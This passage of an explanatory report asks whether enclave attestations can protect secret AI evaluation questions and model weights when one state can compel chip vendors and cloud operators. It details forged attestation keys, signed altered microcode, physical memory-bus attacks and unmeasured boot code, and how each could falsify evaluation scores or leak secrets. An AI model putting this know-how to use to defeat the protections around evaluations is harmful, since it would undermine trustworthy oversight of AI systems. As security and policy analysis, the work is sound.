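# Can enclave attestations be trusted when one state has legal power over the chip vendors and cloud operators?

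## How an enclave proves itself, and whose word the proof rests on

A secure enclave is a part of a processor, or a protected virtual machine, that shields running code and data from the owner of the machine. Cloud companies rent out computing power by running many virtual machines (simulated computers) on one server, under a control program called the hypervisor. When a language model runs on such a server without an enclave, its weights (the numbers that training produces, and the developer's main asset) are unencrypted in memory, along with the users' prompts and the model's answers. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hypervisor, the host operating system or a person with physical access can then read all of it. An enclave encrypts this material in the server's memory and on the links between chips. A remote customer cannot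 see whether a machine has this protection, so the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report of which code is running in the enclave and on what kind of chip and firmware. Whoever acts on the report, for example by sending secrets into the enclave, is called the relying party.

Evaluators of AI models took up enclave attestation because evaluators and developers each have secrets they don't want to reveal to the other. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface shows the developer the questions, which may then end up in the next model's training data. A developer who hands over the model's weights risks losing control of them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a report by staff of Google, the nonprofit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights to keep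 a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that the debate has mostly overlooked the evaluators' own secrets, and that outsiders can hardly trust an evaluation if the evaluators had no privacy from the company they were testing.

Suppose a European government's evaluator has secret test questions about biological weapons, and a US developer has a model whose weights must stay secret. They agree to run the test in an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor paired with an NVIDIA GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, in a US cloud company's data centre. The developer sends in encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions. Code that both have approved puts the questions to the model and releases only the score.

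### From measurement to the release of secrets

Before the evaluator sends anything, it must verify that the enclave is real and is running the agreed code. As software loads into the enclave, the processor measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. Each layer then measures the next before passing control to it, from the boot firmware through the operating system to the application. A matching hash proves that the enclave started with one exact set of software, but to learn what that software does, the evaluator needs the source code and a reproducible build, a build process that gives everyone who repeats it the same file and therefore the same hash.

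Measurement also has gaps. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that after startup the host machine can add memory pages that never enter the report. The usual remedy is a small, reviewable piece of startup code that checks the signature on everything it launches. Cloud companies also tend to put their own code into the protected machine, especially the firmware for the first stage of booting. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud service offering confidential virtual machines let a customer audit the whole chain.

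The processor puts the measurements into a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the hardware. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how AMD fuses a secret into each processor's silicon for this purpose. On Intel processors, a small enclave supplied by Intel signs the report, and an additional key certifies that the signing key was created on genuine hardware. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines this additional key as unique to the processor and its firmware level. A valid signature proves that whatever produced the report had the right key. The evaluator has to assume that the key exists only inside the chip, but attackers have extracted such keys through hardware attacks.

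A signature from an unknown key proves nothing, so the evaluator must also learn whose key it is. The vendor issues a certificate for each chip's public key, and the evaluator follows the chain of certificates up to the vendor's root certificate, which it accepts without further proof. Intel distributes the certificates, along with lists of those it has revoked, through an online service. The chain proves only that the vendor has vouched for this key. The evaluator assumes that the vendor vouches only for keys inside genuine, unaltered chips. This assumption has no mathematical support and depends on how the company guards and uses its certification keys.

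The GPU must be verified separately. NVIDIA runs a verification service for its chips and publishes the reference values that customers compare with the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* also describes a live service that reports whether a chip's identity certificate is still valid. A customer can ask for a joint check of both chips. Intel then verifies the processor's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns NVIDIA's signed answer inside its own. The evaluator then depends on both vendors, and a failure at either is enough to expose the questions.

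The report also includes the version of the processor's microcode and security firmware, the lowest-level software in the machine. The evaluator can set a minimum version, for instance to exclude older ones with known vulnerabilities. The chip's signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware cannot pass as up to date. This proves that the chip runs vendor-signed firmware no older than the minimum. Intel and AMD keep the source code closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild the firmware from it, and the evaluator has to assume that the vendor signs only trustworthy versions. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that this layer is identical for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use it to single out one victim. That argument is sound for operators, but it does not cover a vendor that signs a special version for a few machines.

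The evaluator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and rejects any report that does not contain it, so that nobody can replay an old report from a healthy machine. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator waits until every check has passed before encrypting its questions to that key, and the developer does the same with the weights. ANSSI explains that this order matters because the software image reaches the machine unencrypted, so the operator could read any secret inside it from the start. This procedure assumes that whoever performs the checks works for the evaluator. Many cloud customers leave the checks and the release of keys to the operator's own key-management service, which lets the operator decide when to unlock the data, even though the enclave was supposed to keep the operator out.

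If the proof holds, the evaluator learns something fairly narrow. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains that, in the related case of grant evaluation, attestation certifies that the correct model processed an unaltered input in the correct environment, but not that the model's output was any good. By the same reasoning, running a badly designed safety test in an enclave does not make it a better test.

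### Three things at stake

The developer wants to keep the weights secret. The evaluator wants to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train for them, and a government's questions may reveal what it knows or fears. Both of them, and everyone who later reads the score, want to know whether the named model took the named test and got the reported score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at the University of Cambridge with secrecy and truth as separate design goals. The enclave publishes an attestation that ties the hashes of the model and the test to a single aggregate score. A second attestation, issued when members of the public use a model, lets them check that it is the one with that score. Without the second attestation, a true result could describe a model that nobody uses.

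The distinction matters because protecting secrecy can conflict with proving the truth of a result. Schnabl and colleagues note that the parties could run the same audit on several vendors' enclaves and let each reader choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score more credible but the weights and questions less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them. A sceptic can ask for a doubtful test to be run again, but a leak is permanent and may go unnoticed.

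If the feared attacker is the US government, the European evaluator has more at stake in the attestation than the developer does. The government has little need to break an enclave to get the weights, because it could go directly to the developer, a US company that already holds them. But the evaluator's questions may exist nowhere in the United States except inside the enclave. The attestation is almost the only protection the evaluator has for those questions, and almost its only reason to believe the score.

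### Whom the enclave is meant to stop

ANSSI divides possible attackers into four groups:

- Another tenant, meaning a different customer on the same server, who should see only their own data but may pick up traces of other people's through timing and similar side effects.
- A malicious administrator of the host, such as a rogue employee, who can start, stop and modify virtual machines and read or write their memory.
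- A physical attacker with access to the server, possibly the cloud company itself, who can tap the memory and the connections between components and, with enough skill, extract keys from the chip.
- The manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, such as the factory that makes the chips, who is able to copy the private keys inside the hardware. ANSSI puts into this same group attackers "with a very high power to coerce suppliers".

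Enclaves are designed mainly to keep a machine's administrator from reading or altering what runs inside them. The vendors' stated security targets exclude physical attacks, and the design assumes that the manufacturer is uncompromised, so it doesn't cover supply-chain attacks by states either. The vendors have therefore never promised to protect a European government against an attacker that uses US legal compulsion.

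Vendor-rooted designs offer one safeguard against the companies themselves because they rely on two of them. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee, so a user who thinks they have too little incentive to do so can be very confident in it. ANSSI attaches the same no-collusion condition. Relying on that condition is reasonable against commercial misconduct, since both firms would risk their reputations for one customer's data. It is much less reasonable against a government with authority over both, which could order them to cooperate regardless of their incentives.

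### Which firms, under whose law

In the running example the roles fall out as follows.

| Role | Who fills it | Home jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the processor, signs its firmware, certifies its attestation keys | Intel or AMD | United States |
| Does the same for the GPU | NVIDIA | United States |
| Manufactures the chips | TSMC for AMD and NVIDIA; mostly Intel itself for Intel | Taiwan; United States |
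| Runs the data centre and supplies boot firmware for the virtual machine | Google, Microsoft or Amazon | United States, with local law also applying at a European site |
| Checks the attestation | Often Intel, NVIDIA or the cloud operator; the evaluator can do it | United States, or the evaluator's own country |
| Releases the keys to the test questions | Often the cloud operator; the evaluator can do it | United States, or the evaluator's own country |
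| Owns the weights | The developer | United States |
| Owns the tests | The evaluator | A European state |

The evaluator can take back some of these roles by running the verification software on its own machines and holding its own keys until the checks pass. This requires more expertise and adds another system that may fail. The chip vendor keeps the root of trust and the signing of firmware no matter who does the checking. Intel supplies the certificates and other data that a verifier needs, even when someone else does the verifying, and expects users in production to keep local copies of them.

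Google Cloud lets customers in regulated industries have Intel's service, rather than Google's, verify certain machines. Separating the firm that runs the server from the firm that verifies it guards against a dishonest operator, but both firms are American, so the same state has legal power over them. Of the main processor designs that ANSSI lists, one comes from outside the United States, that of the British firm Arm. But Arm mostly licenses its designs, so the company that builds the chip would ordinarily hold the keys.

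### When the operator is also the root of trust

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is both operator and vendor for its Nitro Enclaves. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* identifies the Nitro hypervisor, AWS's own software, as the root of trust. The hypervisor produces the attestation, and AWS's certificate authority signs it. The certificate chain ends in a 30-year root certificate whose subject line lists the organisation as Amazon and the country as US.

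AWS describes Nitro as a set of purpose-built cards, a security chip and a hypervisor that leave its staff no way to reach customers' data. It has written the controls into its service terms and obtained an outside review. These are serious commitments, but an evaluator who relies on them is taking AWS's word about its own system. Schnabl and colleagues, who built a prototype on Nitro, say that everybody involved must trust the hardware vendor, in their case AWS. The prototype ran without a GPU and cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

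Attestations from a data centre in Europe may still rely on the same Amazon root certificate as those from America. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, in its edition for the European Sovereign Cloud, lists the same certificate and fingerprint as the American documentation, and so does the Chinese edition of AWS's Nitro Enclaves page. This evidence is weak, because the pages are near-copies of the American ones and the European page warns that details may vary by region. An evaluator would have to inspect an attestation from the region itself to confirm which root it uses.

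For legal compulsion, the difference between AWS and Intel or AMD is one of degree. An order to AWS alone could cover both the machine and the key that signs its attestations. With an Intel processor in Google's data centre, the same government might need two companies to cooperate, so more people would know about the order and have a chance to object or leak it.

### Confidential evaluation so far

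A 2024 pilot with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the US developer Anthropic came close to the running example. It was run by OpenMined, which develops PySyft, open-source software for computing on data that its owners do not share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the hardware as a confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with AMD's SEV-SNP protection on the processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services verified the attestations. Anyone could run such a service, as the paper notes, but the certificates would still lead back to AMD and NVIDIA.

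Neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The two sides took 28 minutes to agree on the computation and run it, including little more than a minute for transfer and execution. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the pilot had not reached the central milestone of protecting two organisations' actual confidential assets. The British test therefore showed that two organisations could work through the procedure together, but neither had to decide whether to trust an American attestation with something valuable.

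Google and its partners took that further step in 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with its own private prompts, and the evaluation nonprofit AVERI tested it with unused questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The technical report describes an Intel processor with TDX protection and an NVIDIA H100, both in Google's own cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the pilots in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), writing that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts.

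Trask and colleagues' report on the Google pilots is more guarded. Some of the model's code stayed proprietary, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process takes private signing keys as an input. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this meant the evaluators had to trust Google more. Google thus owned the model, operated the data centre and checked the attestation, and the only other companies behind the hardware's guarantee were Intel and NVIDIA.

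## What a chip vendor or cloud operator could do if ordered

Suppose the US government wants to see the European evaluator's questions about biological weapons and orders the companies behind the enclave to help. Whether or not US law allows such an order, in most cases the companies could carry it out using powers they already have for their ordinary work. Chip vendors issue certificates and sign firmware, and cloud operators start virtual machines and maintain servers.

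### What the vendor could do

A vendor could generate an attestation key on an ordinary computer and certify it as if it belonged to a genuine chip. Whoever held that key could sign a report containing the agreed software hash, the latest firmware version and the evaluator's nonce, even though no enclave existed. This forged attestation would pass every check because its signature would be valid and its certificates would lead back to the vendor's real root. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay from a group that works on Ethereum blockchain infrastructure, lists phony certificates among the most obvious holes in the scheme.

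A vendor that kept a copy of an existing chip's secret could also impersonate that chip. Outsiders know only part of what the vendors keep. According to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a report by the Greek security firm CENSUS, Intel stores each processor's root provisioning key in Intel's own secure hardware and can re-sign attestation keys. The report also describes the private key that certifies attestation keys as accessible only to Intel. That cannot be quite right, because researchers later extracted one such key from a running server.

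AMD has two kinds of attestation key. It derives one from secrets unique to each chip and the other from a seed on its own key server, with a separate seed for each cloud company. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) compared the three largest cloud companies in *SoK* and found that AWS's confidential virtual machines on AMD chips (a different product from its Nitro Enclaves) use the second kind. AMD therefore holds the seed for those machines' attestation keys.

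According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), users of current enclaves have to trust, among other things, that the manufacturer does not know the attestation keys. But a vendor that can certify new keys seldom needs to have retained old ones. A retained key would be useful mainly against an evaluator that insists on one particular chip whose certificate it already knows.

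For both kinds of forgery, the forger has to have the fake ready before the evaluator connects. The evaluator encrypts its questions to the enclave's own key, not to the attestation key, so a copy of the attestation key would not decrypt questions already sent to a genuine enclave.

The vendor could also sign altered firmware. The best evidence of what this would allow comes from CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in AMD's processors. Vendors use signed patches to correct microcode, the layer inside a processor that determines how it carries out each instruction. AMD's chips checked those signatures badly, so researchers at Google could write their own patches that the chips accepted. *EntrySign* (Nspace and spq, 2025), a talk by two of the discoverers, explains that they could run arbitrary microcode on every AMD processor from the Zen generation to Zen 5 and change how instructions behaved. AMD said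 that an attacker with administrator rights on the server could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine (quoted in SecurityWeek, *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*).

AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode and, on some platforms, new security firmware, and customers can confirm the fix in the attestation report. The fix stops anyone without AMD's signing key from loading their own microcode, but AMD still can. The flaw showed that anyone who can get the chip to accept their microcode can defeat the enclave. This is only indirect evidence of what AMD could do if ordered, because nobody has shown AMD signing a harmful patch.

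An evaluator would have trouble noticing altered microcode. The attestation report identifies microcode by its version number, so a special build with the same number as the ordinary release would look the same. Intel's reports also contain a hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines, and an evaluator can compare this hash with a known value. But microcode works at a lower level than the module, so altered microcode could presumably make the chip report whatever hash the evaluator expects.

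*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers, using only software, extracted the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. They first exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited weak access controls on the fuses that store the seed. The chip computes its attestation key from the seed and the firmware version, so someone with the seed can produce the key of a fully patched chip and sign as though the machine were up to date. AMD would not need the decryption flaw, because its own signature is enough to get code onto the security processor.

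Customers who rely on a verification service to check reports can be deceived more simply, because the service can approve a report that should have failed. CENSUS calls such a service an additional trust anchor, meaning one more party the customer has to trust. Microsoft runs its service inside an enclave with its own attestation, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that the code was closed, so customers could only compare its hash with a value that Microsoft supplied. An evaluator can avoid this deception by checking the raw report on its own machine.

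Even then, the evaluator relies on the vendor for information about which firmware is safe. Intel assigns each level of hardware and firmware a status, the best being "UpToDate". If Intel knew of a flaw and left the status unchanged, customers who followed its guidance would go on accepting vulnerable machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a serious flaw in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. The flaw let the server's operator turn a protected virtual machine into a debuggable one and read its memory. The assessment advises customers to check in their attestation reports that migration support is off until the fix is fully deployed, but customers can follow that advice only if they know about the flaw.

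A vendor could go further and alter the chip's design, for example by adding logic that leaks private keys. Flashbots discusses such hardware trojans at length, and closed designs make them hard for customers to find. But the vendor would have to add a trojan before the factory makes the chip, and it would normally go to every buyer, so it would be poorly suited to an order about one evaluation next month.

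### What the operator could do

The operator usually supplies the first code that runs inside a protected virtual machine. Eisoldt and colleagues examined five products, four of them confidential virtual machines and one a container service, and in every one the customer had to trust the operator as well as the chip vendor. The reasons differed:

- AWS published its firmware, and customers could rebuild it and get the same hash. But AWS also ran the customer's operating-system image through a closed tool before launch, and the chip's report did not cover the operating system.
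- Google kept its firmware source closed, so customers could compare the firmware's hash only with a value from Google.
- Microsoft placed a closed layer of its own between the customer's operating system and the chip. The layer fetched a report at startup and stored it, so an evaluator's nonce never entered the hardware's report, and the evaluator could not tell from it whether the report was fresh.

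Microsoft's container service did give direct access to the chip's reports, but it ran on a closed Microsoft operating system, which customers had to trust to enforce their rules about what could run. The 2024 pilot with staff of the UK institute used a confidential container on Microsoft's cloud.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Microsoft has since published the source code of its layer, and Google publishes its firmware files with signed hashes. Outsiders still cannot rebuild either one and confirm that the result matches what is running. A matching hash therefore proves only that the customer got the file the operator meant to send, which may be one the operator was ordered to alter.

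The same essay describes a weakness that would remain even if Google published everything. When a virtual machine starts, the server gives it a description of its hardware, called the ACPI tables, which contain small programs that the operating system runs. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called BadAML, in which malicious tables could read and change a protected machine's private memory. On Google's cloud, the tables arrive through a channel that the chip does not measure. On Intel machines, the firmware can record a hash of the tables in a register called RTMR0, but Google signs no reference value for it.

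CENSUS found the same gap from the customer's side when it tested Google machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 chips in early 2025. Google later used this combination in its evaluation pilots. CENSUS matched some of the measurements exactly but did not calculate the expected value of RTMR0, which varies too much to reproduce easily. Without that value, an evaluator cannot tell ordinary tables from malicious ones.

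After startup, many cloud machines rely on a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a physical security chip. A TPM stores hashes of each piece of software as the machine boots and signs them on request. AWS runs the virtual TPM outside the protected machine, under its own hypervisor. Microsoft runs it inside, but Eisoldt and colleagues could not inspect the code or find out how it generated its signing key. An operator that controls this program could make it sign the hashes of a healthy machine while different software was running. ANSSI considers a virtual TPM outside the protected machine unverifiable even if its source code is public, because the customer has no proof that the published code is what is running.

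### Physical access: WireTap and TEE.fail

The operator also has physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix demonstrated two physical attacks on enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and defenders of enclaves could argue that such attacks required a well-equipped laboratory.

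| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Products affected | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| What the researchers extracted | A key for signing SGX attestations | Intel's certification key for a machine; on AMD, an application's signing key from inside a protected machine |
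| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

Both attacks observe the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory. They work because current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns in the traffic reveal secrets. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. In *Poster*, their summary of TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain that dropping this variation allowed the protected memory to grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

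With Intel's certification key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report. They took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", and according to the Ritual engineer's essay, a forged report full of nonsensical measurements still verified at that highest level. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU work unprotected. On AMD's chips, they reported extracting an application's key from a protected machine, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the operator, but they did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

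Neither vendor intends to fix this on existing chips. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel has told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

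Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating-system kernel. An intruder would find that hard to get, but a cloud operator already has it and also controls physical access to the servers. Most of the researchers' demonstrations concerned blockchain networks in which strangers host the machines, so they show what a data centre's owner could do but are little evidence of how well a large data centre would resist an intruder.

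An Intel key from one machine can also be used to forge a report on any other. An operator could therefore extract a key from a spare server in a private workshop, leaving no sign on any customer's machine. The Ritual engineer calls physical attacks "loud" because someone would have to get equipment past guards and cameras and attach it to a live server, but that applies only if the attacker needs the memory of the very machine the evaluator is using. The engineer also notes that Intel attestations from Google's cloud contain no signature by Google tying the chip to its premises. An evaluator using that cloud cannot tell from the attestation whether the chip is in the data centre or somewhere else.

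### Who has to cooperate

In the table below, "all three" means the secrecy of the weights, the secrecy of the tests and the truth of the reported result.

| Power | Who must cooperate | What it breaks | Could the relying party notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a key outside genuine hardware | Vendor, plus whoever can divert the connection, usually the operator | All three | Not from the attestation, unless it accepts only chips it already knows |
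| Sign altered firmware for a few machines | Vendor to sign, operator to install | All three | Unlikely, since a special build can carry an ordinary version number |
| Return a false verdict from a verification service | Whoever runs the service, plus the operator of the bad machine | All three, for anyone who relies on the verdict | Yes, by checking the raw report itself |
| Leave a known flaw in "trusted" status | Vendor, plus someone able to exploit the flaw | Depends on the flaw; up to all three | Only after someone else publishes the flaw |
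| Supply unmeasured or closed boot code | Operator | All three | Usually not; an unexpected hash would show, but some code has no hash to check |
| Control the virtual security chip | Operator | Truth of the result first; both secrets if they are released on its word | Not if the customer cannot inspect it |
| Read secrets from memory through physical access | Operator | Both secrets; the truth too if it extracts an attestation key | No |
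| Learn of a flaw before the public | Whoever found it or received the report, plus someone able to exploit it | Depends on the flaw; up to all three | Not before publication |

The operator appears in most rows, even where the power belongs to the vendor, because a vendor's signature alone does not let anyone read the questions. If Intel certified a false key, the evaluator's connection would still go to a genuine enclave in Google's data centre. Google could direct the connection to an unprotected server, but that server could not normally produce a report with a valid Intel signature.

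Intel and Google could together forge an attestation. Intel would certify a key that it generated itself, and Google would install the key on an ordinary server and route the evaluator's connection there. The server would sign a report containing the agreed hash, the evaluator's nonce and a new encryption key, whose private half Google could read in memory. The report would pass every check. Google could then read the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights as they arrived, and return any score it was told to, with a valid attestation attached. NVIDIA would not need to take part, since TEE.fail showed that an attacker who had subverted the processor's attestation could borrow a genuine GPU's. Having two chip vendors in the chain therefore offers less protection against a forged report than it might seem to.

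The vendor could also sign an altered version of the firmware for the operator to install on a single server. Acting alone, the vendor would have to send that version out with its normal updates, where it would reach thousands of customers and any researcher who chose to analyze it. Exploiting the AMD microcode flaw required administrator rights on the machine, which the operator has by definition.

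According to ANSSI and Trask and colleagues, an enclave's protection depends on the vendor and operator not colluding. These examples support that condition but show that it is not sufficient. An operator can act through closed boot code without the vendor's help, and since TEE.fail it can also obtain a working Intel key by itself. The vendor's help would still be useful. Intel could revoke a stolen key if it discovered the theft, but a key it had issued on purpose would remain valid for as long as Intel wished. A cooperating vendor might also be able to impersonate the exact chip an evaluator had chosen in advance.

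Some engineers think enclaves still offer useful protection against such orders. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google until 2025, as saying that the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She argues that no company would routinely order staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could ruin a business worth billions. This is a good reason to doubt that these powers would be used on a mass scale, but a weaker one to rule out a single operation against one foreign government's tests, which might involve only a handful of people. The number of people needed also depends on the method. Attaching equipment to a live server takes a team, but according to the essay, one insider with the right access might be able to tamper with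 the system that builds the firmware.

### Knowing about a flaw before everyone else

A government could get much of the same benefit just by learning of a flaw before relying parties do, without making anyone sign or install anything false. Researchers normally report flaws to the vendor privately so it can prepare a fix, as Google's researchers did with the AMD microcode flaw and the TEE.fail researchers did with theirs. In the meantime, every attestation from an affected machine is technically genuine, but anyone who knows the flaw and has the necessary access can bypass the enclave's protections.

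Unlike forced signing, this power only requires a company to pass on information about a flaw, which it might do willingly, and someone else then exploits the flaw. The company issues no false certificate and leaves no altered firmware for an investigator to find. The advantage is temporary because another researcher may find and publish the same flaw, though a vendor could prolong it by delaying the fix or keeping the machine's status at "UpToDate". Exploiting the microcode flaw also required administrator rights on the server, so a government using such a flaw would need the operator's help or would have to hack the operator.

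A government might also learn early of a weakness in the cryptography, for instance from a company whose AI models found it. If the weakness were in the algorithm used to sign a vendor's certificates, the government could forge them without the vendor's knowledge, which would give it more power than anything in the table. Intel's attestation keys are elliptic-curve keys, according to CENSUS. The attacks described above extracted keys or bypassed checks, and none broke the mathematics of elliptic curves.

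## Secret orders under US surveillance and data-access law

A chip vendor or cloud operator has little commercial reason to expose the European evaluator's questions, so the risk depends largely on whether the US government can order it to. The government has four main legal routes. Congress wrote none of them with enclaves in mind, and they differ in who can receive an order, what the order can require and who approves it.

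| Power | Who can receive the order | What it can demand | Approval beforehand | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | "Electronic communication service providers" | Data and technical help | A secret court approves general rules once a year, not each target | The provider, in the same court |
| Individual FISA order | Any person the court specifies | Data and technical help | A judge of that court, for each target | The recipient, in the same court, though FISA sets out no special procedure for it |
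| National security letter | Phone and internet companies; under related laws, banks and credit agencies | Records about customers, but not content | None outside the FBI | The recipient, in an ordinary federal court |
| Warrant, court order or subpoena under the Stored Communications Act, as extended by the CLOUD Act | Communication and cloud providers | Stored data | A judge for content in practice; a subpoena is enough for basic records | The provider, and sometimes the customer if the government gives notice |

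### Section 702 directives

Section 702 let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a court order for each person. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how they will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) approves it for up to a year. The two officials can then serve directives on providers.

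The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) reproduces part of one directive. Under it, the government supplies "selectors" from time to time, such as a target's email addresses, and the company must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish this acquisition" while keeping the acquisition secret. A directive can therefore demand technical help as well as data. After a company receives a directive, the government can add targets without returning to court. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a community news site, the intelligence agencies estimate that they had 349,823 targets in 2025.

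The European evaluator would qualify as a target because it is outside the United States and FISA's definition of a "person" includes foreign governments. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to US national security or foreign affairs, and a government's secret questions about biological weapons plausibly meet that description. A current certification would also have to cover the subject, but the public seldom learns what current certifications cover.

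Google, as the cloud operator, would qualify as a provider even without the wider definition that Congress adopted in 2024, because the older definition already included any "remote computing service". A House of Representatives committee report describes such a service as providing computer storage or processing to the public, which fits a rented virtual machine well.

The developer's weights are harder to obtain this way. Section 702 has never allowed the government to target a US company. In 2024 Congress also banned, without exceptions, the collection of messages that merely mention a target but are not to or from it. With the evaluator as the target, the government could collect the questions it sends to the enclave and the score it receives. The weights travel from the developer to the enclave, so the government could collect them only if it treated the shared enclave as the evaluator's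 end of the communication.

### The repeal and what remains of the law

A sunset clause repealed Section 702 and the rest of FISA's Title VII, including the provider definition, on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire. Title VII still governs them, and companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits. A company can still challenge its directive, and the FISA court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. In 2008 the court took the same view of directives under an earlier law that had expired.

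Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, though the government had not published the order. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the certification ends on 17 March 2027. Until then, an operator with an existing directive must accept new selectors. A company that received its first directive after the repeal would have stronger grounds to object, because the transition rule preserves directives "issued" under the old law. The company could argue that the government can no longer issue new ones. The government could reply that the rule also preserves the authorization on which a new directive would rest.

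Supporters of Section 702 hoped to renew it through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 18 November, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican Senator Mike Rounds had described this plan to Politico. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted a renewal before the new Congress took office, because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards.

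Congress does not appear to have restored the law or changed the definition by early December. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described Section 702 as lapsed, but its news about the defence bill dated from 18 November, when House and Senate negotiators had not settled the question. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House bill and no compromise text, which is weak evidence because the committee may not have updated the page.

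The form of any renewal would matter to the chip vendors. H.R. 8035 would bring Section 702 back unamended, including its wide definition of a provider. S. 3893 would narrow that definition and require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. The warrant requirement has dominated the public debate, but it would protect only Americans, not a European evaluator. A narrower definition could help the evaluator by excluding companies that supply the hardware.

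### Does the 2024 definition cover Intel and AMD?

Several press reports have told European readers that US surveillance law covers hardware manufacturers. Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* asserts that the law now "explicitly" covers them, so secret orders could compel Intel and AMD to cooperate with US intelligence. The Register made the same claim in a May 2026 feature, which Shadhin WiFi reposted as *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control*. Both articles rely on engineers for their technical points, and neither quotes a lawyer or the relevant legal text.

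The wording was a response to a case that the government lost. In 2022 a company, whose name is still secret, asked the FISA court to excuse some of its services from a directive. The court agreed that the company was not a provider for those services, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, quotes a lawmaker as saying that the FISA court then told Congress to close the loophole and Congress changed the definition. The group treats it as public knowledge that the change concerned data centres for cloud computing.

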